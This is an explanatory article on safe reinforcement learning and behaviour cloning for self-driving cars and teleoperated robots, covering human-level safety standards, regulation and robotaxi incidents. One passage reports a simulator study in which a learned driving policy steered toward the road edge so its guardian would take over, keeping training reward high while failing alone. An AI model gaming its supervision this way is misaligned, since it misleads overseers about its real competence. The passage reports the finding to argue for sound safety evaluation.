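# Safe reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and teleoperated robots: proving a policy no worse than its human demonstrators before deployment

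## What are demonstrations, policies and autonomous operation?

A self-driving car or a robot needs a controller, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers can train a controller on recordings of people doing the task. They can then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which shifts it towards actions that lead to more of some numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to do this without causing harm, either during learning or afterwards. One branch of it, safe policy improvement, computes a new controller from a fixed set of recordings and guarantees, with a stated probability, that it is at most a stated margin worse than whatever produced the recordings. When people produced the recordings, the guarantee compares the new controller with those people, and it is most useful before the machine acts by itself.

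Self-driving cars move to autonomous operation in stages. Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety operator in the front passenger seat of each car. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reports that Tesla tested cars without that operator in December and began paid rides with no monitor aboard in January 2026, though only in a few cars at first. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised by 20 August. Two weeks later, Tesla claimed a million unsupervised miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a monitor still rides along under California's permit rules.

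The Robotaxi rollout illustrates the handover, but it isn't evidence about how well a copy of human drivers performs. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes the basic method for copying them. Engineers record the actions human drivers take in different situations, train a controller to predict the action from the situation, and then update the controller by reinforcement learning.

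*LocoPilot* (2026) gives an example from teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine at a distance or through an interface. The researchers collected 289 teleoperated episodes on a robot that can move around and handle objects, 259 of grasping and 30 of pushing. They trained a vision-language-action model on 258 of the episodes and kept 31 for validation. This type of model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of actions. The operator then stopped controlling the robot, and the network sent commands through the same interface the operator had used. It could pick up a cube and place it on a target in the simplest scenes, where both were in view and the cube didn't need complicated turning.

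### The vocabulary, worked through at one junction

The example here is a car waiting to turn at a junction while another car approaches, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The *state* is the description of the situation available to the controller, such as the layout of the road and the positions and speeds of everything on it. The *action* is what the car does next, here either wait or go. After each action, the car receives a *reward*, a number that the designers fix in advance, such as 10 for completing the turn, −1 for a second of waiting and −990 for a collision. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. In this example, γ is 0.9.

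A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. If 80 of 100 recorded drivers waited in this state and 20 went, a policy that copies them waits with probability 0.8.

The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return after taking that action and following the policy from then on. If going succeeds 99 times in 100 and ends in a collision once, then Q(go) = 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 990 = 0. If the car waits a second, the other car has passed and the turn is safe, so Q(wait) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The policy's average Q-value in this state is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus that average, which is 1.6 for waiting and −6.4 for going. Waiting more often therefore improves the policy. If the car waits 90% of the time, the average rises to 7.2.

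This comparison depends on the collision rate of one in a hundred, which has to be estimated from records. With only 20 recorded turns, there is an 82% chance that the data contain no collisions. In that case, the estimated Q-value of going would be 10, higher than the 8 for waiting, and a method that picked the action with the higher estimate would send the car out every time.

The definitions also assume that the state contains all the information relevant to what happens next, which is called the Markov property. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors doubt that driving has this property, because the next state depends on how other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave. Human decision-making also fits the formalism poorly. *Safe Policy Learning from Observations* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2018) points out that a human's choice generally depends on the history of the episode and not just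 on the present state.

*Behaviour cloning*, the copying step, is supervised learning of a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the recorded situation. It ignores rewards, so at the junction the clone learns to wait 80% of the time however large the penalty for a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see two difficulties with it. An exact match is often impossible because drivers differ from one another and the same driver is inconsistent, and small errors can then accumulate into large ones over a drive. A clone may therefore do worse than the people it copies. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards. In its standard form, the controller repeatedly observes a state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to higher returns.

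### Why training starts from recordings

A controller that starts from random behaviour at the junction goes about half the time and learns about the −990 by colliding. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, measured collisions during training in a driving simulator that records one unit of cost for each. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, both modified to limit this cost, were trained on a single map. One accumulated about 285 units over 200,000 steps, and the other about 452 over 185,000. The paper equates 200,000 steps with roughly 11 hours of driving, so the algorithm with the lower total incurred a unit of cost about every two minutes.

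The same paper reports a trial in which a person at a steering wheel watched the learning controller drive and took over when they saw danger, as a driving instructor would. Total cost fell to about 6 units in 15,000 steps, and the resulting policy completed 90% of its test drives. Most of the reduction came from needing far fewer steps, though the cost per step also fell by a factor of three to six. This was a preliminary trial on one map in simulation, and the learner still incurred about one unit of cost every eight minutes, a rate nobody would accept on a public road.

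Even with a patient supervisor, a statistical obstacle remains. Suppose that an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre earns a return between −1 and 1, and that an accident, with probability p, lowers the return by r. Accidents then lower the expected return by p × r. Unless r is much larger than 1/p, a policy could earn a higher expected return by accepting a few crashes for the sake of smoother overtaking. But the variance of the return grows with p × r², which is then larger than 1/p. If p is one in a million, the standard deviation exceeds 1,000, on returns that otherwise stay within 1 of zero, and estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.1 takes at least a hundred million manoeuvres. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors therefore took safety out of the learned part altogether. Their learned policy chooses what the car should try to do, and a conventional, untrained planner with hard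 constraints decides how to do it safely.

Exploration is also a problem for robots, where it risks broken equipment and lost hours rather than traffic accidents. *BEE* (2026), which trains robots on tasks that require millimetre precision, describes free exploration as "far too costly on real robots" and relies on human corrections instead. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus acknowledge that a controller could instead train safely in a simulator and move to the real world later, but they prefer to start from recordings of others' behaviour because the simulator approach takes substantial engineering work.

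Starting from recordings avoids a random initial policy, but the policy can still get worse during later training. In *Constrained Policy Improvement for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus call both randomly initialised policies and algorithms that might suddenly degrade while improving a policy unacceptable for tasks such as autonomous driving. Changing a good clone is risky because the Q-values that guide the change come from past data, as in the example of the 20 turns at the junction. The paper uses driving as motivation, but its experiments are on a two-choice gambling problem and Atari video games.

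### One expert, or many people of unknown skill

The word "demonstration" is used for two kinds of data. Sarafian and colleagues use it only in the strict sense, for operation that someone performs in order to teach. The demonstrator may be an expert who is likely to take the best action in each state, or may deliberately explore to show what the environment is like. Sarafian and colleagues use "observations" for records of people doing the task for their own purposes. These people's skill varies and isn't known in advance, and their records may not cover parts of the state space.

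Observations are cheap to collect because no one has to hire and brief an expert. Different people also get into different situations, so a crowd can cover some that a single expert never meets. The test data in the 2018 paper were observations of non-experts, with roughly 1,000 crowdsourced episodes for each of four Atari games. Each record holds the state, the action, the reward, a marker for the end of the episode and an index for the player. Without such an index, no one can tell afterwards whether a risky turn was one driver's habit or an occasional lapse by all of them.

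The difference changes what "no worse than the demonstrators" can mean. A single expert provides one policy to match, but a thousand drivers provide a thousand, so the comparison needs a stand-in, such as the average behaviour across their pooled records. Recordings from ordinary car owners are observations in this sense. Teleoperated recordings made for training, like those in *LocoPilot*, are intended as demonstrations, but if a company hires many operators of unequal ability, its data will have most of the same problems as observations. Even one person's performance is uneven. *BEE* treats human corrections as reliable along some dimensions of a movement and variable along others, and weights them accordingly. Below, "demonstrator" means anyone whose recorded driving or teleoperation is used to train a policy, expert or not.

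### Teleoperation as teacher and as rescue

Robot builders use teleoperation to produce training data, and operators of deployed machines use it to get a stuck machine moving again. The two uses may involve identical equipment, but they affect safety claims in different ways.

Teleoperation can keep supplying data after the first policy is trained. *π*0.6* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, trains a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, the robot's own runs, and corrections that expert teleoperators make while the robot is working. A second network estimates how much each action helped, and the policy trains with these advantage estimates as an extra input. The company reports that the trained model folds laundry in real homes, assembles boxes and makes drinks on a professional espresso machine.

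When teleoperation is used as a fallback, a person takes over after the machine has already failed to handle the situation. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two low-speed crashes in Austin that happened under remote driving, both with a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers aboard. In July 2025 a remote operator took over at the monitor's request, sped up, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Remote staff at other companies typically advise the driving software rather than drive. Two crashes are too few to show how often remote driving goes wrong, but they do show that a human takeover does not guarantee a safe outcome.

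These crashes also show why a log has to record who was in control. Attributing them to the autonomous policy would make it look worse than it is, but leaving out every stretch that ended in a call for help would make it look too good, because the policy could not handle those stretches. If the company later trains on data from the rescues, it adds situations that are rare in ordinary driving, but the actions come from people working under unusual conditions.

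### From recording to operating alone

The usual sequence runs as follows. "Offline" means that the computation uses fixed records and does not run the machine.

| Stage | Who controls the machine | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | A person, driving or teleoperating | Records of states, actions, outcomes and demonstrators |
| Imitate | Nobody; training uses the records | A policy that copies the demonstrators |
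| Improve offline | Nobody; training uses the records | A policy that favours actions with higher estimated advantage |
| Test | The policy in a simulator, or nobody when the test uses held-out records | Estimates of return and of failure rates |
| Operate under supervision | The policy, with a person ready to take over | Records of its runs and of takeovers |
| Operate alone | The policy | Service, and further records |

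Real projects skip or repeat stages. *LocoPilot* went from imitation to runs on the robot with no reinforcement learning in between, while *π*0.6* uses data from supervised operation for further training.

"Safe before autonomous operation" means that the evidence of safety must be available, at the latest, before the policy moves from supervised to unsupervised operation. Sarafian and colleagues want it earlier. They require an improvement over the recorded behaviour to be safe before any further interaction with the environment, so the proof must come at the end of offline improvement, before even a supervised run.

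A good argument for the earlier deadline is that a supervised run measures the policy and its supervisor together. Peng and colleagues give an example from their simulator, this time with a trained expert policy as the guardian instead of a person. When they removed the part of their method that penalises takeovers, the policy learned to steer straight for the edge of the road. The guardian then took over almost constantly and drove well, so the reward during training stayed high. When tested without the guardian, the policy completed none of its drives.

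For the purposes of a safety claim, operation is autonomous when no person is controlling or continuously supervising the machine. It can be hard to tell from outside when supervision has ended. Observers of the January 2026 rides in Austin saw a second Tesla following the driverless one. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reports claims that the safety monitors had moved into the second car, and notes that no one had officially confirmed its purpose. If someone in that car was watching throughout and could step in, those rides were still supervised, even with nobody in the front seats of the driverless car.

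## Why should the policy be no worse than the people who taught it?

The argument for a human floor, meaning a minimum level of safety equal to what people already achieve, runs as follows:

1. People do the task now, and they cause a certain amount of harm.
2. Handing the task to a machine must not raise the expected harm.
3. Harm from a bad first policy is often irreversible, and a fleet of machines running the same policy repeats it.
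4. Therefore, evidence that the policy is no worse than people must come before the handover.

The conclusion mostly survives scrutiny, but the premises need some qualification, and "people" could refer to several groups with very different safety records.

### Do the premises hold?

People now drive most, but not all, of the trips that self-driving cars would take over. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that robotaxis could draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer per passenger-mile, and that cheap rides could increase the total distance people travel. On those trips, a car that only matches a human driver adds harm. A robot's demonstrator may also work differently from the person whose job the robot takes. The operators in *LocoPilot* moved a cube through a teleoperation interface, but a warehouse worker would use their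 hands and probably make fewer mistakes, so a policy that matched its teleoperators could still be worse than the worker it replaces.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) adopted a strict form of the premise about expected harm. It considered licensing an automated system unjustifiable unless the system was expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for a computer driver that is no less safe than a human one and ideally safer.

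Someone could reject even the looser version and accept extra deaths for a few years if this brought much safer cars sooner. Koopman and Widen reply that this moves risk from future road users onto present ones for a benefit that may never arrive. There's also less need for the trade when training starts from demonstrations, because a company can keep improving a worse-than-human policy with recorded and supervised driving instead of putting it on the road unsupervised.

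Finding a fault before launch is much more valuable when a fleet shares one policy, because a single test benefits every car. Sharing a policy does not itself change the expected harm. If a thousand cars each cause three injury crashes per million miles, the expected harm is the same whether they run one policy or a thousand different ones. But suppose human drivers also cause three, and engineers give their new policy a 90% chance of causing only one and a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it cause 21. Its expected rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3, the same as the human rate. If a test could reveal the fault before launch, the engineers would leave people in control whenever it found one, and the expected rate would fall to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

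Faults can also show up in many cars at once. Koopman and Widen mention a defective software update, a power cut that disables traffic signals and an overloaded mobile network as possible triggers.

A company could instead launch ten cars, watch them closely and expand slowly. This limits the damage and should catch common faults, but it would reveal little about rare ones, since Koopman and Widen put US road deaths at about one per 74 million miles. No feasible test drive before launch is long enough to measure a death rate that low either. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, argues against a numerical target partly because the government wouldn't know whether a vehicle had met it when deciding whether to authorise the vehicle. Evidence before launch therefore has to come mostly from other sources,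 such as estimates from recorded data, simulation and tests of behaviour.

### Five meanings of "no worse"

The policy could be compared with the average demonstrator, every demonstrator, the best demonstrator, the average member of the public, or a careful and competent driver. An invented example shows how these standards can give different thresholds. Three demonstrators drive equal distances, half by day and half at night. Per million miles, Ana causes 1 injury crash by day and 5 at night, Ben causes 2 and 2, and Carl causes 6 and 8. Their overall rates are 3, 2 and 7, with an average of 4. In this example, the average member of the public causes 5, and a careful and competent driver causes 2.5.

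Policy P causes 2 crashes per million miles by day and 5 at night, or 3.5 overall. Policy Q causes 1 by day and 3 at night, or 2 overall.

| Standard | Rate to match | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member of the public | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| Average demonstrator | 4 | Passes | Passes |
| Careful and competent driver | 2.5 | Fails | Passes |
| Best demonstrator (Ben) | 2 | Fails | Passes |
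| Every demonstrator, by day and at night | 1 by day, 2 at night | Fails | Fails |

If performance is measured by a single overall score, being no worse than every demonstrator is the same as being no worse than the best one. The two requirements differ only when performance is compared situation by situation. The policy then has to match Ana by day and Ben at night, which none of the three demonstrators can do.

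A policy that passes the average-demonstrator standard can still increase harm, depending on which drivers it replaces. If Ana, Ben and Carl each let policy P drive a million miles for them, crashes fall from 12 to 10.5. If only Ana and Ben do so, crashes on their miles rise from 5 to 7. A company whose first customers are unusually careful drivers could make the roads more dangerous, even with a policy that is safer than the average demonstrator.

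The order of the standards in the table isn't fixed either. Professional drivers hired as demonstrators may be much safer than the public, so a policy could beat the public average and still be less safe than its demonstrators. If the demonstrators are ordinary car owners, their average may be well below the careful and competent standard.

One clear advantage of comparing a policy with its own demonstrators is that they usually drove the same type of vehicle on similar roads. Koopman and Widen show why this matters with a hypothetical fleet of new automated cars that has 10% fewer deaths than the national average. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and switching on the computer driver makes the new cars less safe than they would be with a person driving. They call this a risk subsidy. A comparison with people driving the same new cars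 would expose it.

### What do the law and official ethics require?

Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. Section 2 had not come into force by August 2026, and no vehicle can be authorised under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) gave 9 September as the closing date for responses and expected the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

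The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, had earlier proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and a level of safety above that of the average driver. The department considers careful and competent to be higher than average, because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers as well as skilled people who are sometimes careless. Its draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would also allow a higher one. Some respondents thought this too low for a machine. The department replied that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that requiring one would delay deployment.

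The draft describes the standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as those drivers. This is the weakest step in its case, because a car could satisfy an examiner in every situation on the test and still handle a rare one badly. Annual monitoring of the fleet, which the Act also requires, would catch some of these failures, but only after the handover.

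Even for a single crash, it is hard to tell whether a careful driver would have done better. In January 2026, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, while a fully attentive human in its model would have hit her at about 14. Koopman thinks a Waymo model of this type is too simple because it considers only how a driver responds once the conflict is visible. A careful driver might already have slowed down on a street full of schoolchildren.

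The United Nations has adopted a similar standard in UN Regulation No. 185, whose general safety requirement is that an automated driving system be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs dates the adoption to the session of 22–26 June 2026. UN News (2026) expected the regulation to enter into force about a month later, whereas the Department for Transport, writing before the adoption, expected early 2027. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and a safety case, and their systems cannot rely on learning that modifies the system in real time. This seems to allow reinforcement learning between software releases but not in a car on the road. The German commission, however, accepted systems that learn during operation if they meet the safety requirements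 and make driving safer.

The European Union supports the UN regulation. Koopman and Widen describe the prevailing criterion in the EU, as in the US, as the absence of unreasonable risk, which does not by itself require comparing the car with human drivers. In a later essay, Koopman illustrates what this criterion can miss by imagining a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Investigators might find no specific defect to fix, yet the roads would be more dangerous than they are now, because most drivers today are older and the young ones improve with age.

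None of these rules covers a robot that folds laundry or picks up cubes. General machinery and product-safety law still applies, but it has no ready equivalent of the "careful and competent" standard. There is no test or official code for folding laundry, as there is for driving. A builder who wants the robot to be no worse than people has to decide which people to compare it with, whether they work by hand or through an interface, and which failures count as harm.

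### What does an average leave out?

Average driving includes much that nobody would want a machine to match. Koopman (2024) links 28% of road deaths to alcohol or other impairment, 26% to speed, 9% to distraction and 2% to drowsiness. If impaired drivers cover a negligible share of the miles, then for every 100 deaths that average drivers cause, unimpaired drivers would cause 72 over the same distance. A policy 10% safer than average would cause 90, or 25% more than unimpaired drivers.

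The British draft requires human comparison data to represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The training records need similar attention, because any trips by drunk or drowsy drivers become part of the baseline and lower the level of performance that the proof guarantees.

Average risk can also fall while one group's risk rises. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that the public would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Official texts are mostly consistent with his view. The German commission ruled that people who create a risk by travelling must not sacrifice those who are not involved. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face more harm than before, and the British draft tells manufacturers to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk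 to any group. Each group then needs its own minimum safety standard and its own data. This makes the proof harder, because a fleet with plenty of recorded crashes may have very few involving cyclists.

Return is also a flawed measure because a policy trained by reinforcement learning can earn more than human drivers while colliding more often. In the junction example, the rewards, without discounting, are 10 for completing the turn, −1 for each second of waiting and −990 for a collision. Human drivers who wait three seconds and never collide earn 7 per turn. A policy that waits one second and collides once in a thousand turns earns on average −1 + 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 990 = 8. A proof that the policy's return is no worse than the human return would be correct, even though the policy causes collisions and the human drivers do not.

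The designers could raise the penalty but, as with the overtaking manoeuvre, it would have to grow as collisions became rarer. A separate limit on collisions is a better remedy because a policy can't make up for exceeding it by saving time, though the rate of rare collisions remains just as hard to estimate.

### The school-bus recall

Some dangerous driving never appears in crash rates. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month. The problem affected software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Waymo had updated all of the more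 than 3,000 affected cars by 17 November. When Waymo announced a voluntary recall in December, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, including some after the recall, Blad reports. At least one later violation began with a human error. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found that on 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Six vehicles passed that bus in total, and none crashed.

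CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who said there had been no collisions in these events and that Waymo was safer around school buses than human drivers. He noted that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. People in Austin drive far more cars than Waymo does, so a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Even if Waymo is right about the average driver, a careful and competent driver stops for the bus. A policy cloned from ordinary Austin drivers would presumably learn to pass some stopped school buses, and could still be no worse than its demonstrators.

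A fleet operator can at least correct every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers. Here, the update reached every affected car but may not have fixed the fault. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported in November that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents came after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

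### Does waiting cost lives?

These extra requirements take time to meet, and people die on the roads in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND, used a model to compare allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the earlier introduction saved more lives over the long term under every combination of conditions they explored, possibly hundreds of thousands over 30 years. Kalra called waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good", according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

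Their result is an argument against setting the bar far above the human level, but not for setting it below, since even their most permissive rule requires cars to be safer than the average driver. It also assumes the cars are known to be 10% safer. At one death per 74 million miles, a fleet that was 10% safer would need to drive roughly 20 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of demonstrating, at 95% confidence, that it was safer at all. Waymo's driverless record up to January 2025, which the Department for Transport cites, covered 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes are more frequent, so a difference in their rate could be detected sooner, but predicting deaths from them requires further assumptions.

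Koopman agrees that a positive balance of risks is necessary but argues that it is not sufficient. He imagines that every car in the US becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject this outcome. He proposes a set of thresholds that a vehicle must meet together, rather than a single number to minimise, including no more overall harm than comparable human-driven vehicles, no substantial extra risk to any identifiable group, and no driving for which a person would lose their licence. Once a vehicle meets them all, he sees no reason to delay its deployment for further improvement.

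A defender of Kalra and Groves could answer that the 30,000 people matter too, and that public anger doesn't show that saving them was wrong. Koopman concedes that his approach might at first save somewhat fewer lives. His case is more convincing when the pattern of deaths points to a fault that engineers can fix. If every death happens because cars run red lights at school crossings, the company should fix that before launch, and a short delay would save most of the 10,000 as well. If the fix would take ten years, the deaths from waiting that Kalra and Groves calculated become much harder to dismiss.

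## Can a copy of many people perform worse than those people?

There are several ways a copy of many people can perform worse than they did. Under ideal conditions, it performs exactly as well as they did on average, and most of the failures occur when those conditions don't hold.

The policy to copy is the *average behaviour*, which Sarafian and colleagues define by counting. For each state, they pool everyone's records and take the fraction in which anyone chose a given action:

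β(a|s) = (records of action a in state s) ÷ (records of state s)

Copying a single demonstrator is ordinary behaviour cloning. A copy of many demonstrators is a weighted average of their policies, where each person's weight in a state is their share of the records of that state.

Suppose Dina and Erik each make 100 turns at a junction where a driver can either go or wait a second and face the same choice again. Dina always goes at once. Erik waits three times out of four, or about 300 times in total. The pooled records contain 300 waits and 200 goes, so the clone goes with probability 0.4. On average, it faces the choice 1/0.4 = 2.5 times per turn and waits 1.5 times, which is also the demonstrators' average. If the reward is 10 points for completing a turn minus 1 point for each wait, and nobody collides, Dina averages 10 points per turn, Erik 7, and the clone 8.5.

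### Why the average is preserved

The same thing happens in much larger problems. Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s in an episode, averaged over the demonstrators' episodes, and let N(s,a) be the expected number of times that someone takes action a there. With unlimited data, β(a|s) = N(s,a)/N(s). A car can be in state s′ because the episode starts there, with probability ρ(s′), or because an earlier action led there, so

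N(s′) = ρ(s′) + Σ N(s,a) P(s′|s,a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. This equation holds for each demonstrator's visits, so it also holds for their average. Replacing N(s,a) with N(s)β(a|s) gives

N(s′) = ρ(s′) + Σ N(s) β(a|s) P(s′|s,a),

which is the equation that the clone's own visits have to satisfy. If episodes always end, it has only one solution. The clone must then visit every state, and take every action there, as often as the demonstrators did on average. The expected return is the sum of N(s,a) times the reward for each state and action, so it is the same too.

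The argument works for any total summed over the steps of an episode, including the number of collisions. An exact copy therefore collides as often as its demonstrators did, whatever rewards the designers chose. If the rewards are discounted, the equality holds exactly only when these totals are discounted the same way.

The derivation holds even if the demonstrators' moods, habits and memories affect their actions, as long as the recorded state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. It also assumes unlimited data, an exact copy, episodes that end, and the same roads and starting conditions as in the recordings.

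Even then, the guarantee only covers the average over episodes. Someone who recorded half the drives accounts for half of that average, and the clone is still worse than the best demonstrators.

### Too few recordings

Real datasets leave some states out, and the clone has to guess what to do there. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, analysed a clone that copies the recorded frequencies where it has data and acts at random elsewhere. If the total return always lies between 0 and 1, its expected shortfall from the best possible policy is at most about

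(C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N,

leaving out a logarithmic factor. Here H is the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), |S| is the number of states and N is the number of recorded decisions. C* is 1 if the best possible policy produced the data, and it grows as the data cover that policy's choices less well.

More recordings shrink only the second term. The first reflects the demonstrators' own shortcomings, so only the second matters for a clone that just has to match them. Kumar and colleagues show that in the worst case no method that uses only recordings can avoid a shortfall of about the size of the second term, even when the demonstrator is perfect. Driving has an enormous number of distinct states, so in practice a clone depends on treating new situations like similar recorded ones, which this bound doesn't account for.

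### How small errors add up

Errors in familiar states can be just as serious, because they take the clone into unfamiliar ones. A clone that drifts slightly towards the kerb reaches positions that good drivers rarely occupy, so it has few recordings of how to steer back and is more likely to make another error. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

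Suppose a drive has T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator with average probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits. The clone's expected total cost is then at most T²ε higher than the demonstrator's. A ten-minute drive at ten decisions a second has 6,000 decisions, so if ε is 0.0001, the clone makes an average of 0.6 errors per drive. The expected extra cost would be 0.6 if each error added one unit and had no further effect, but the bound allows up to 6,000² × 0.0001 = 3,600.

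An expected extra cost of 3,600 units would be a disaster, since a drive can cost at most 6,000, but it is possible. Suppose the clone makes all its errors at the first decision, which it gets wrong with probability 0.6, and a wrong start costs one unit at every decision until the end. The expected extra cost is then 0.6 × 6,000 = 3,600. If the same errors are spread evenly over the drive, and the first one still costs one unit at every decision from then on, the expected extra cost is about 1,500.

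Most driving errors are less serious, because drivers can correct them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that accounts for this. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the cost if the demonstrator then takes over. If the clone's error rate is ε *in the states it reaches itself*, its extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, this limit is 3 units instead of 3,600. u is small for a slight drift within the lane, but may be as large as the cost of the whole drive for pulling out in front of a lorry.

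The difficulty is keeping the error rate low in the clone's own states, since the original recordings cover the demonstrator's. The same paper introduced *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect the missing data:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would have taken in each of those states.
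4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new clone on all of it, and repeat.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can control the machine part of the time, so that a poor clone doesn't fill the dataset with states that later clones will never reach. After the last round, the engineers keep the clone that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that if each round collects enough data and the number of rounds is roughly proportional to the length of the task, at least one clone's error in the states it reaches itself will be close to the lowest error any single policy could have achieved over all the states collected. In their tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., the method outperformed earlier approaches.

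For a car, step 2 means letting an unproven policy drive. Unless the engineers run this step in a simulator, it conflicts with requiring the proof before even a supervised run. Step 3 also changes the comparison, because if a thousand drivers supplied the original recordings and three employees answer the later questions, the clone increasingly copies the employees.

### Is the quadratic bound too pessimistic?

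Partly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied clones trained with the logarithmic loss, the common method of maximising the probability that the clone assigns to the recorded actions. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given state, they prove that the clone's return falls short by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded episodes.

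If drives are worth up to 6,000 units and there are a million candidate policies and 100,000 recorded drives, the bound at 95% confidence is about 8 units. The older analysis gives a bound of roughly 6,000 units, which guarantees nothing because a drive can't be worth more than that. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so these numbers only illustrate the difference between the two analyses.

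The new bound is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's because the two measure error differently. Ross and Bagnell start from a given error rate per decision, ε, and a clone with that rate can still lose T²ε over an episode of T decisions. Foster and colleagues measure the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in an episode. They show that this chance falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded episodes, however long the episodes are. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the performance gap between a trained agent and its clones did not grow as episodes got longer.

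They also prove that DAgger and similar methods can't improve on this in general if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as in nearly all practical systems. Both results assume that one of the candidate policies is exactly the demonstrator's. That assumption is unlikely to hold for human driving, and DAgger may still help when it doesn't.

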